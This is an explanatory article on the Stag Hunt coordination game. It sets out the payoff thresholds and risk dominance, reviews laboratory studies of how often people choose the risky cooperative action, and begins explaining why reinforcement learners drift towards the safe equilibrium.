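# Risky cooperation in people and reinforcement learners: evidence from the Stag Hunt

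## What is a Stag Hunt, and what makes cooperation in it risky?

The Stag Hunt is a two-player game in which each player chooses between a cooperative action and a safe one without seeing the other's choice. The cooperative action gives the highest payoff if both players take it and the lowest if only one does. The safe action gives a payoff in between, which depends little or not at all on the partner's choice. Economists run the game in laboratories to study how people coordinate, and machine learning researchers use it to test whether programs that learn by trial and error end up cooperating.

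The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, which describes hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, but any of them would run off after a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (2001), by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, identifies the same situation in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If both row, the boat moves. A man who rows alone wastes his effort, while a man who sits idle gets the same result whatever the other does.

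### The payoffs and the two equilibria

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe the game with four numbers: h, g, c and m. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Stag | h, h | g, c |
| Player 1: Hare | c, g | m, m |

So h is the payoff for joint Stag, g for Stag alone, c for Hare against a partner who chose Stag, and m for joint Hare. The game is a Stag Hunt when h > c ≥ m > g. (Several machine learning papers call the actions Hunt and Forage.)

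A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If both players choose Stag, one who switches to Hare drops from h to c. If both choose Hare, one who switches to Stag drops from m to g. If one chooses Stag and the other Hare, the Stag player gets g and would get m by switching, so that pair is not an equilibrium. Joint Stag and joint Hare are therefore the game's two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning those in which neither player randomises. Both players prefer joint Stag, but the fact that it is an equilibrium does not guarantee that they will reach it.

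### How sure of the partner a player has to be

A player who knew her partner's choice would match it, but she has to guess, even if she knows every payoff in the table. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, call this strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the other player will do rather than about the rules or the payoffs.

Let p be the probability she gives to the partner choosing Stag. Stag then pays her ph + (1 − p)g on average, and Hare pays pc + (1 − p)m. Stag is the better choice when

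p(h − c) > (1 − p)(m − g).

The difference h − c is what she forgoes by choosing Hare when the partner turns up for the stag. The difference m − g is what she loses by turning up alone. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the threshold belief:

p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g)).

If h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −6, the forgone gain is 1 and the possible loss is 7, so p* = 7/8 = 0.875. She should choose Stag only if she is more than 87.5% sure her partner will choose Stag too. At exactly 87.5%, Stag yields 0.875 × 2 − 0.125 × 6 = 1 on average, the same as Hare.

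The basin of Stag is 1 − p*, or (h − c) / ((h − c) + (m − g)). It is the largest probability of the partner choosing Hare at which Stag is still worth choosing, so a larger basin means a less risky game. Here it is 0.125. Raising g from −6 to −2, with the other payoffs unchanged, reduces the possible loss to 3 and p* to 0.75, and increases the basin to 0.25. The player can now tolerate a partner who is twice as likely to choose Hare, even though joint Stag still yields 2 and joint Hare still yields 1.

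Only the two differences enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every payoff does not change p*. Adding 2 to every payoff in the game with g = −2 gives the example Skyrms uses, with 4 for joint Stag, 3 for Hare and 0 for Stag alone. Raising c above m, which means that hunting hare goes better when the other hunter is after the stag, does change p*. With h = 2, m = 1, g = −2 and c = 1.5, the forgone gain halves and p* rises from 0.75 to about 0.86, although the payoffs at both equilibria stay the same.

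A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a changing system settles into the same state. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe two players who meet repeatedly, each holding a belief about how likely the partner is to choose Stag. Each player chooses the better action given that belief, then raises the belief after seeing Stag and lowers it after seeing Hare. If both begin above p*, both choose Stag, grow more confident, and keep choosing it. If both begin below p*, the same process leads them both to keep choosing Hare. If they begin on opposite sides, the outcome depends on how each one learns. When starting beliefs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, both players in the game with g = −6 begin above p* in under 2% of pairs and below it in about 77%.

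In another equilibrium, both players randomise, choosing Stag with probability exactly p*. Peysakhovich and Lerer ignore it because even the slightest change in belief moves the players towards one of the pure equilibria.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two conflicting considerations payoff dominance and risk dominance. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player the highest payoff. In a Stag Hunt that is always joint Stag, since h > m. The risk-dominant action gives the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Which action is risk-dominant depends on the payoffs, as the table shows for h = 2 and c = m = 1.

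| g (Stag alone) | p* | Basin of Stag | Average payoff of Stag against a 50–50 partner | Average payoff of Hare | Risk-dominant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.917 | 0.083 | −4 | 1 | Hare |
| −6 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −2 | 1 | Hare |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | Hare |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.25 | 1 | Stag |

Hare is risk-dominant when p* is above 0.5, and Stag is when p* is below it. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses this inequality.) The first three rows are the high-, medium- and low-risk games that Wang, Beliaev and colleagues used to train learning programs in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021). The paper identifies the risk-dominant equilibrium by Harsanyi and Selten's original test, which multiplies the two players' losses from switching away from each equilibrium. For g = −6, the products are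 1 × 1 for joint Stag and 7 × 7 for joint Hare. In a symmetric game the test always agrees with the 50–50 rule, because both compare h − c with m − g.

Researchers disagree on whether the last row counts as a Stag Hunt. Wang and colleagues require Hare to be risk-dominant, while Peysakhovich and Lerer, and Dal Bó and colleagues, also include games where Stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The wider definition is more useful for comparing players because it allows the risk to range from slight to severe. But under that definition, the claim that "people cooperate in the Stag Hunt" means very little without the payoffs.

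Risk dominance is sometimes confused with having the better worst case. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains the risk dominance of joint Hare by comparing worst cases: a hare hunter gets at least m, and a stag hunter may get only g. That comparison favours Hare in every Stag Hunt, including the one with g = 0.5, where Stag is risk-dominant. A player who looks only at the worst case will therefore never choose Stag, even when the basin is large enough that a player who weighs probabilities would.

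The formula also assumes that players care only about their average payoff, not about risk. Dal Bó and colleagues note that the basin of Stag is smaller for risk-averse players. A given loss matters more to these players when payoffs are low than when they are high, so they give more weight to the drop from m to g relative to the gain from c to h.

### Why this is a different problem from the Prisoner's Dilemma

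The Stag Hunt is easy to confuse with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes them by holding the partner's action fixed and examining the choice that remains. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player whose partner cooperates therefore chooses between 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and one whose partner defects chooses between 0 and 1. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so a selfish player does not need to guess what the partner will do.

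His Stag Hunt has h = 4, c = m = 3 and g = 1. If the partner chooses Stag, a player earns 4 by choosing Stag and 3 by choosing Hare. If the partner chooses Hare, Stag earns only 1 and Hare still earns 3. The best choice therefore depends on what the partner does. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up money whatever the partner does, whereas a player who chooses Stag gives up money only if the partner chooses Hare.

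Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn it into a Stag Hunt. Skyrms takes a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator, and adds a 0.6 chance of another round after each one. He allows only two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the partner defects and defect from then on (the "trigger" strategy). The game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, so two trigger players earn 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each and two constant defectors earn 5 each. When a constant defector meets a trigger player, the defector earns 7 and the trigger player 4. These totals satisfy h > c ≥ m > g, with p* = 2/3, so the choice between the two strategies is a Stag Hunt. This holds as long as the chance of another round is above one half; below that, constant defection is better whatever the partner does. We can therefore learn something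 about risky cooperation from experiments on the repeated dilemma, although real players have many more than two strategies.

### Choosing Stag is not the same as being kind

Papers on the Stag Hunt use "prosocial" to mean at least three things: choosing Stag, caring about the partner's payoff, and raising the two players' total payoff. Wang and colleagues define prosocial behaviour by the sum of rewards and also call hunting the stag the prosocial option. Peysakhovich and Lerer call a player prosocial when her goal is a weighted mix of both payoffs, (1 − α) times her own plus α times her partner's. A player with α = 0 is purely selfish, and one with α = 0.5 counts both payoffs equally.

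In the game with g = −6, a player can choose Stag for purely selfish reasons. If she is 90% sure that her partner will choose Stag, she expects 1.2 from Stag and 1 from Hare. A player with α = 0.5 also counts the harm that her choosing Hare would do to a partner who chose Stag, so she needs to be only about 44% sure, instead of 87.5%, to choose Stag. She will still choose Hare if she is less sure than that. Choosing Stag can also lower the pair's total payoff. If the partner chooses Hare, the total is −6 + 1 = −5, but it would have been 2 if both had chosen Hare.

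Psychologists also use the word inconsistently. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2022), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, found a relevant definition in only 70 of 273 articles on these subjects in four leading journals. Some definitions depend on the intention to benefit others, some on actual benefit, and some on whether society approves of the act. Pfattheicher and colleagues also distinguish the act from its motive. For example, an employee who flatters the boss to win promotion intends to make the boss feel good, but for selfish reasons.

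Stag choices alone therefore do not reveal altruism. They are at least as informative about what a player expects the partner to do. Skyrms writes that rational players need "a measure of trust" to hunt the stag, and a selfish player can have a lot of trust in a partner.

### The question about people and learning programs

A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its reward, which in a Stag Hunt is the payoff. A simple one keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff, usually takes the action with the higher estimate, and occasionally picks one at random. Its exploration rate is how often it picks at random. An independent learner treats the other player as part of its environment rather than as a decision-maker.

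If the partner's habits stay fixed, such a program's estimate for Stag settles near the average of h and g, weighted by how often the partner has chosen each action. Stag then overtakes Hare at the same threshold p*, even though nobody gives the program a belief p. But a partner who is also learning changes its habits. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the partner as part of the environment is accurate when the partner's behavior is fixed and breaks down when both are learning at once.

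The literature gives different impressions of whether people take the risk of choosing Stag more readily than these programs do. Wang and colleagues write that advanced learning algorithms and people both often choose the safe option, and Peysakhovich and Lerer remark that people often fail to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with a common type of reinforcement learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that people cooperated more, particularly where cooperation was risky.

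The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because people may often retreat to Hare yet do so less often than a learning program facing the same payoffs. The laboratory study that Wang and colleagues cite as evidence of human caution also used a harder game, in which a whole group's payoff depends on its least committed member. Hume thought that neighbours could agree to drain a meadow together far more easily than a thousand people could. In two-player games, Dal Bó and colleagues found that the share of people choosing Stag rises with the size of Stag's basin of attraction.

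## How often do people choose the risky option?

The view that people are cautious in these games rests largely on two sets of experiments from the early 1990s. One used a group game that is much harder than a two-player Stag Hunt. The other used a Stag Hunt in which Stag had a small basin of attraction and the players were strangers who could not talk. When economists changed those conditions, they often found that people chose Stag far more frequently, so any estimate of how often people take the risk depends heavily on which experiment one treats as typical.

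### The minimum-effort game

For the group game, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, brought together 14 to 16 students at a time. Each student privately chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If every student chose effort 7, each earned $1.30. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10, while effort 1 paid $0.70 whatever the others did. This is a Stag Hunt with many players and seven effort levels, and it is an equilibrium for all players to choose the same level, whichever it is. The students could not communicate, and after each round they normally learned only the group's lowest effort.

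*Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that 31% of the students chose effort 7 in the first round and only 2% chose effort 1. Cooperation then collapsed, and 72% had reached effort 1 within ten rounds, according to *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991).

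Confusion about the rules does not explain the collapse. In some sessions, the experimenters then removed the charge for effort, so choosing 7 could never cost a student anything. In the first round without the charge, 84% of students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters brought the charge back, 84% dropped to effort 1 within five rounds.

Choosing the risky option requires much more confidence in each partner when the group is large. Suppose a player is choosing between effort 7 and effort 1. Choosing 7 gains her $0.60 if everyone else chooses 7 and loses her $0.60 if anyone chooses 1, so she needs to be more than 50% sure that nobody will choose 1. With one partner, she needs to be more than 50% sure of that person. With 14 others who choose independently, each has to be about 95% likely to choose 7, because 0.95 to the 14th power is roughly one half.

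Some of the same students later played in pairs with the same payoffs. Their efforts changed without a clear trend when they had a new partner every round. When they kept the same partner, 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds, even though they had just seen cooperation collapse in the large group. Di Girolamo (2015) likewise found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six. The collapse in large groups is therefore weak evidence about how two people play a Stag Hunt.

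Crawford's later paper compares the students in these experiments with a reinforcement learning model by the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. Players in the model become more likely to repeat actions that have paid them well, without working out which action would have paid best. The model adjusts about ten times more slowly than the students did. It fits the large-group data much better if every player learns from the most successful action in the whole group, which is closer to what a person who understands the payoff table can do.

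### The Stag Hunt between strangers

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues ran the two-player game in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). Players earned 1,000 points each if both chose Stag. A player who chose Hare earned 800 whatever the partner did, and a player who chose Stag alone earned nothing. These payoffs give p* = 0.8 and a basin of 0.2. In the version without communication, players changed partners every round and met each other player only twice.

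*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) used three games, each with a basin of 0.2, and ran them for 75 rounds. *Playing Safe in Coordination Games* (Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues, 2003) used four games with basins of 0.25 or 0.5 and ran them for eight rounds. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) compiled the share of players choosing Stag at five points in each of these experiments.

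| Experiment | Basin of Stag | Rounds | First round | After a quarter | Halfway | After three quarters | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0.2 | 22 | 57% | 27% | 7% | 0% | 3% |
| Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck | 0.2 | 75 | 63% | 35% | 31% | 27% | 24% |
| Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues | 0.25 or 0.5 | 8 | 61% | 69% | 66% | 69% | 66% |

Roughly six players in ten chose Stag at the start of all three experiments, but the experiments differed in whether players kept choosing it. The Schmidt experiment was short, but that can't fully explain its high final rate of Stag choices, since the rate in Cooper's experiment had already fallen to 27% after five or six rounds. Schmidt's games were also easier. In half of them the basin was 0.5, so neither action was risk-dominant.

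Battalio and his co-authors wanted to know whether anything besides the basin matters. In the notation used earlier, the average payoff of Stag minus that of Hare is

(p − p*) × [(h − c) + (m − g)].

The term in square brackets, which they call the optimisation premium, measures how much a player gains by choosing the better action, for a given distance between her belief and the threshold. Their three games had the same p* but premiums in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.6. *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), reports that play settled down faster when the premium was larger. So two games with the same threshold can produce different behaviour, because players lose more from a wrong choice in one than in the other.

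Silva's full collection covers ten experiments and 182 sessions, all with changing partners and no communication. On average, the share of Stag choices fell from 61% in the first round to 37% in the last. Over a third of the sessions come from the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, whose players mostly faced 16 games at once. Without those sessions, the average fell from 69% to 45%. Either way, most people chose Stag at first and Hare by the end.

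The averages also conceal a split. In the last round, at least 80% of the players still chose Stag in 18% of the sessions.

### How far the payoffs explain the differences

Dal Bó and colleagues tried to learn what separates the successes from the failures. They obtained raw data on 970 subjects, in 90 sessions and 18 treatments, from eight earlier experiments, including the three above. They kept only two-player games in which partners changed and could not communicate. They compared treatments in period 1 and again in period 8, the last period that every experiment reached.

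The link between the basin's size and the share of Stag choices grew much stronger with experience. In period 1, the basin's size had no clear effect beyond whether Stag was risk-dominant. The estimates imply that by period 8, a basin larger by 0.1 raised the share of Stag choices by about 18 percentage points.

But the basin left much of the variation in Stag choices unexplained. Among treatments with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the share of Stag in period 8 ranged from 0% to 90%. Some of that spread came from the experiments' designs. Where the basin was 0.2, players chose Stag more often in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more times. The data also included little variation in the basin, since 72% of the treatments had one between 0.2 and 0.33, and Stag was risk-dominant in only two.

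Silva compares two games from an experiment by Kendall (2022) that have the same optimisation premium and a basin of about 0.46. Joint Stag pays 1 point more than joint Hare in the first game and about 71 points more in the second. After 75 rounds, 50% of players chose Stag in the first game and 88% in the second. Silva concludes that people also respond to how much better the cooperative outcome is, which is not part of the formula for p*. In Silva's data, a measure that weighs the payoff of joint Stag against the risk predicted choices better than the basin did.

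### Sixteen games on one screen

To get more variation, Dal Bó and colleagues ran their own experiment with 70 students at Brown University. In each of 15 periods, a student played 16 different games at the same time with a partner they had not faced before. Each player always earned 90 points if both chose Stag and 60 if both chose Hare. The payoff for choosing Stag alone (g) was 10, 20, 30 or 40, and the payoff for choosing Hare against a partner who chose Stag (c) was 25, 45, 65 or 85. Students saw the actions labelled only as "1" and "2". At the end, the experimenters picked one game from one period at random and paid $35 per 100 points.

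Averaged over all 16 games, 61% of choices were Stag in period 1 and 51% in period 15. The table shows nine of the games.

| c (Hare against Stag) | g (Stag alone) | Basin of Stag | Stag in period 1 | Stag in period 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.091 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.2 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 10 | 0.333 | 44% | 10% |
| 65 | 30 | 0.455 | 56% | 36% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.529 | 59% | 40% |
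| 65 | 40 | 0.556 | 73% | 84% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.565 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.6 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.765 | 84% | 97% |

The share of students choosing Stag tends to rise with the size of Stag's basin of attraction, and the gap in that share between the riskiest and the least risky game grows from 44 percentage points to 88 over the 15 periods. In period 1, 40% of the students chose Stag in a game where it was the better bet only if they were at least 91% sure that their partner would choose it too. Some may have been that sure, but it seems more likely that many had not yet worked out how bad a bet it was.

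Risk dominance is a poor guide to how often people choose Stag, because it is neither sufficient nor necessary for cooperation. Stag is risk-dominant when its basin is above 0.5, but only 40% of people chose it in period 15 of the game with a basin of 0.529. In the earlier experiments, some sessions reached 100% Stag in games where Hare was risk-dominant. In the new experiment, the game with a basin of 0.2 ended with more Stag than the game with a basin of 0.529.

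The games with basins of 0.529, 0.556 and 0.565 are almost equally risky by this measure, yet the share of Stag choices ended at 40%, 84% and 57%, respectively. The payoff for choosing Stag when the other player chooses Hare seems to have had an extra effect on choices. By period 15, an extra 10 points of possible loss (m − g) reduced the share of Stag by almost twice as much as an extra 10 points of forgone gain (h − c) increased it.

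Dal Bó and colleagues also use a looser definition of the Stag Hunt than the one given earlier, because they let c fall below m. When c is 45 or 25, a player who chooses Hare earns 60 if her partner also chooses Hare, but only 45 or 25 if her partner chooses Stag, so Hare is risky too. In two of the games, the lowest possible payoff, 25, goes to a player who chooses Hare when her partner chooses Stag. Seven of the eight games in which Stag is risk-dominant have c below m.

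The fall in the average share of Stag from 61% to 51% comes entirely from the eight games where c is 65 or 85, and Hare therefore guarantees at least 60. In those games the share fell from 51% to 30%, while in the other eight it rose from 70% to 72%. The games where it fell have a truly safe option, and they are also the ones most like the Stag Hunts that machine learning researchers use.

### Why the same game can end in opposite ways

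Groups of similar students sometimes ended with very different rates of choosing Stag. In Dal Bó and colleagues' game with c = 25 and g = 10, the share choosing Stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Results also varied over 75 rounds of Kendall's game with a 1-point advantage for joint Stag. Silva reports that one session ended with everyone choosing Stag, one with almost everyone choosing Hare, and two with an even split.

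The belief dynamics described earlier would produce this pattern, because a few lucky or unlucky meetings in the first rounds can tip a whole group towards Stag or Hare. Consistent with this, sessions in Silva's collection grew less alike over time. The standard deviation of the share of Stag choices across sessions rose from about 20 percentage points in the first round to 34 in the last.

The number of sessions can therefore matter more than the number of people. Seventy students in four sessions made over a thousand choices in every period of Dal Bó and colleagues' main experiment. But students in the same session influenced each other, so the experiment provides only four independent observations of where a group ends up.

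### Playing one game at a time

In games with a middling basin, people chose the risky option less often on the 16-game screen than earlier experiments would suggest. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that the screen itself caused the difference. They had 134 new students each play just one of two games from the screen, with basins of 0.6 and 0.385, for 15 periods, again with a new partner each time.

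Students who played only one game chose Stag more often than those who played 16 different games. In the game with a basin of 0.385, the share choosing Stag fell over time from 47% to 20% among students who played all 16. Among those who played only that game, the share started higher and rose to a high level with experience, even though Hare is risk-dominant. In the game with a basin of 0.6, the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant in period 1, but it widened after the first two periods and lasted until the end.

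One possible reason is that 16 games are a lot to think about. To test this, the experimenters added three intermediate actions to each of the two games, so players had a five-by-five payoff table instead of a two-by-two one. People behaved much as they did in the simple single-game version, so a larger table alone did not deter them from choosing Stag.

They found better evidence for spillovers between games. In period 1, students chose Stag more often in a game when the neighbouring games on the screen had larger basins. The estimated effect was modest, at about 2.5 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the average basin of the four adjacent games. It was no longer statistically significant in period 15. Spillovers probably explain only part of the gap.

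The single-game results are more suitable for comparison with learning programs, at least when the program trains on one payoff table at a time. Comparing such a program with people who faced 16 games at once would make people look more cautious than they are when they face only one.

### Is it just a dislike of risk?

Someone who dislikes gambling with money has a reason to avoid Stag whatever she thinks of her partner. If this were the main reason people chose Hare, these experiments would measure attitudes to financial risk more than trust.

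Economists have a way to separate the two. They pay in lottery tickets instead of money. In a second version of the 16-game experiment, with another 70 students, a player who earned X points had an X% chance of winning $35 and otherwise won nothing from the game. Let u be the value she places on winning and v the value she places on not winning. The expected value of X points is then

(X/100) × u + (1 − X/100) × v.

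A player's expected utility increases linearly with her number of points, X, however much she dislikes risk, because twice as many points always means twice the chance of the same prize. A player who follows expected utility theory should therefore try to maximise her average number of points, as the formula for p* assumes.

The payment method made very little difference. Dal Bó and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two methods in three of the 16 games in period 1 and in none by period 15. They also found no consistent difference between the earlier experiments that paid in lottery tickets and those that paid in money. Cooper and colleagues had paid in lottery tickets, a method meant to neutralise risk aversion, and Stag choices still fell to 3%.

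However, the test works only if people treat probabilities as the theory requires. Devetag and Ortmann call the early uses of the method "laudable but problematic" and note that few researchers had measured risk attitudes directly. Still, the result makes it more plausible that people who choose Hare are worried about what their partner will do. Other psychological explanations, such as a special aversion to losses, remain possible.

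### Meeting again and talking

Most of the experiments so far made cooperation difficult by pairing people with partners they could not talk to and would rarely or never meet again. Relaxing either condition changes the results considerably.

Clark and Sefton (2001) had some players keep the same partner and others change partners each round. Devetag and Ortmann report that in the first round, 60% of players with a fixed partner chose Stag, compared with 30% of those who would change partners. Nobody had any experience to go on yet, so the difference must come from thinking about later rounds. With a fixed partner, it can be worth losing a round or two to show that you are willing to choose Stag.

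People who meet repeatedly in a small group can choose Stag most of the time, even when it is risky. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) kept people in groups of eight for 75 rounds, so each person could expect to meet each of the others about ten times. Joint Stag paid 1, Stag alone paid 0, and Hare paid an amount x that changed at random every round, which makes p* equal to x. In the last ten rounds, players chose Stag about 90% of the time when x was above 0.5 and almost always when it was below. Dal Bó and colleagues also showed people many different payoffs, but they ruled out repeat meetings. That might explain why the results differ so much, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

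People also choose Stag more often when they can send messages before choosing. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, both players always chose Stag when both could send a message, but some pairs failed to do so when only one could. This is possibly because the receiver learns what the sender plans, but the sender still has to guess whether the receiver believed the message.

The economist Robert Aumann argued that such messages should help only under certain payoffs. Suppose joint Stag pays 1,000, Stag alone pays 0, joint Hare pays 700, and Hare against Stag pays 900. A player who has already decided on Hare earns 900 if her partner chooses Stag and 700 otherwise, so she has a reason to promise Stag to persuade her partner to choose it. Her partner therefore learns nothing from the promise. In Cooper and colleagues' game, Hare pays 800 either way, so a player who plans to choose Hare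 gains nothing by promising Stag. According to Devetag and Ortmann, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) compared these two sets of payoffs with and without two-way messages and found support for Aumann's argument.

People can also signal their intentions with money. In a game related to the minimum-effort game, nine players earn more when the group's median effort is higher, and less if they deviate from it. Crawford reports that all six groups settled on an inefficient effort level. The experimenters then auctioned the nine places among 18 people before each round. All eight groups bid the price so high that only the best equilibrium could earn it back, and they reached that equilibrium within five rounds. Anyone who pays that much presumably expects full cooperation, and the other winners can infer this.

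Devetag and Ortmann conclude from results like these that people probably coordinate more often than not, both in experiments and in everyday life. Silva's figures seem to contradict this, but Silva left out every session with communication or fixed partners, so the disagreement is about which conditions are normal. People at work or in a family usually know each other and can talk, so the optimistic view is probably closer to the truth for them. The evidence favours the pessimistic view for one-off encounters between strangers who don't communicate.

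### How much individuals differ

Silva notes that in the published version of Dal Bó and colleagues' paper, most subjects roughly followed a rule of choosing Stag whenever Stag's basin of attraction exceeded a personal cut-off. People therefore differ mainly in how much risk they will accept before switching to Hare. Half the choices in a game could also be Stag if everyone chose at random with equal odds, or if half the people always cooperated and the other half never did, but neither explanation fits the data well.

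Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, measured the tendency to choose Stag in 606 students at Purdue University and tested whether it carries over to another task. The students first played seven Stag Hunts without learning the results. Joint Stag paid 70, Stag alone paid 10, and Hare paid between 20 and 60, so the basin ranged from 0.17 to 0.83. Each student's score was the share of games in which they chose Stag, with each game weighted by its basin. Choosing Stag in only the four safest games would give a score of 0.74, and choosing it in only the four riskiest would give 0.40. Students who chose Stag when it was safer therefore scored higher than students who chose it equally often but haphazardly.

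The students then played a team game in matches of three rounds with the same partner. In each round they first decided whether to spend 15 points to raise the payoff from successful teamwork for the rest of the match, then chose between a team task and an individual task. A student earned 73 points for choosing the individual task, 17 for choosing the team task alone, and initially 87 if both partners chose the team task. These initial payoffs form a Stag Hunt with a basin of 0.2, the same as in Cooper and colleagues' experiment.

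In Gill and colleagues' study, however, people chose the risky team task 86% of the time. They knew they would keep the same partner for three rounds, and their investments increased the basin. When each investment added 10 points and both players invested in the first round, the basin rose from 0.2 to 0.38. People were also more likely to choose the team task after seeing their partner invest, probably because they took the investment as a sign of what the partner would do next.

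When theory predicted that investing was worthwhile, students with higher Stag Hunt scores were modestly more likely to invest, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's mental states, were about 2 points more likely to invest. The test asks people to identify emotions from photographs of eyes. Cognitive ability, measured with visual puzzles, had a smaller effect that was only weakly significant.

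The effects on pairs were larger. A pair whose average Stag Hunt score was one standard deviation higher was 7 percentage points more likely to achieve the best possible result, which pairs reached in 43% of matches overall. The corresponding effect for theory of mind was 5 percentage points. Gill and colleagues also cite Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), who found that people who choose Stag in a single Stag Hunt are more likely to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

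## What do reinforcement learners settle on, and why?

Most people in the experiments chose Stag in the first round, presumably because they expected others to be drawn to the larger payoff too. An untrained reinforcement learner has no such expectation and usually starts by acting more or less at random, as does its partner. Against a random partner, Stag has a lower expected payoff than Hare whenever Hare is risk-dominant, so two independent learners usually drift towards Hare in these games. They don't always end there, because the outcome also depends on where they start, how much they explore and which learning rule they use.

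### Policy gradient: adjusting the probability of each action

A policy-gradient learner stores how likely it is to take each action and adjusts those probabilities directly. In a one-round Stag Hunt it needs only one number, θ, which sets its probability of choosing Stag:

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

At θ = 0 the learner chooses Stag half the time, and a higher θ makes Stag more likely. The learner picks an action using these probabilities, receives a payoff, and changes θ to make actions with higher payoffs more likely.

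To find the average direction of these changes, let y be the partner's probability of choosing Stag. The learner's average payoff is

x[yh + (1 − y)g] + (1 − x)[yc + (1 − y)m],

and the rate at which this payoff rises with θ is

x(1 − x) × [y(h − c) − (1 − y)(m − g)].

The term in square brackets is the average advantage of Stag over Hare, which is positive only when y is above the threshold belief p*. The factor x(1 − x) affects the speed of learning but not its direction. It is largest when the learner chooses Stag half the time. It is close to zero when the learner nearly always takes the same action, because the learner then gets little experience of the other action.

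In the game with h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −6, p* is 0.875. If both players choose Stag half the time, the bracket is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 7 = −3 for each, so both become less likely to choose Stag. Once both have fallen to 40%, the bracket is −3.8, so the push towards Hare is stronger. If both had started at 90%, the bracket would have been +0.2 and they would have moved slowly towards joint Stag.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient agents on this game with different values of g. Selfish pairs often failed to reach joint Stag, and their results depended on how much an agent lost by choosing Stag alone.

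In a more recent experiment, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, started pairs of learners from 441 evenly spaced combinations of probabilities of choosing Stag. Ordinary policy gradient led to joint Stag from 27% of these combinations. Every pair used the same learning rule and payoffs, so the difference in outcomes came from the initial probabilities.

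### Q-learning: estimating what each action is worth

A Q-learner stores an estimate of each action's value, called a Q-value, instead of a probability. In a one-round game, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets how far one payoff moves the estimate. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0 for Stag falls to −0.6 after the learner chooses Stag alone and receives −6. If both players choose Stag the next time, the payoff of 2 raises the estimate only to −0.34.

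In games with many steps, the learner also counts the rewards it expects later, giving less weight to those further away. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that in a one-round game this term adds the same amount to the estimates for Stag and Hare, so it doesn't affect which is higher.

The learner usually chooses the action with the higher estimate and sometimes picks at random. Without those random picks, a learner that had one bad experience with Stag might never try it again.

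A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a Q-learner that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The network lets it handle situations too numerous to list in a table, such as the possible images on a screen. A DQN also stores past experience and trains on random samples from it. A one-round Stag Hunt has only one situation, so the network just has to learn two numbers, one for stag and one for hare. Its failures in this game therefore can't be due to difficulty recognising situations.

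Like a policy-gradient learner, a Q-learner with accurate value estimates will choose Hare more often against a partner who chooses Stag half the time. This lowers the partner's expected payoff from Stag even further.

### How exploration makes Stag riskier

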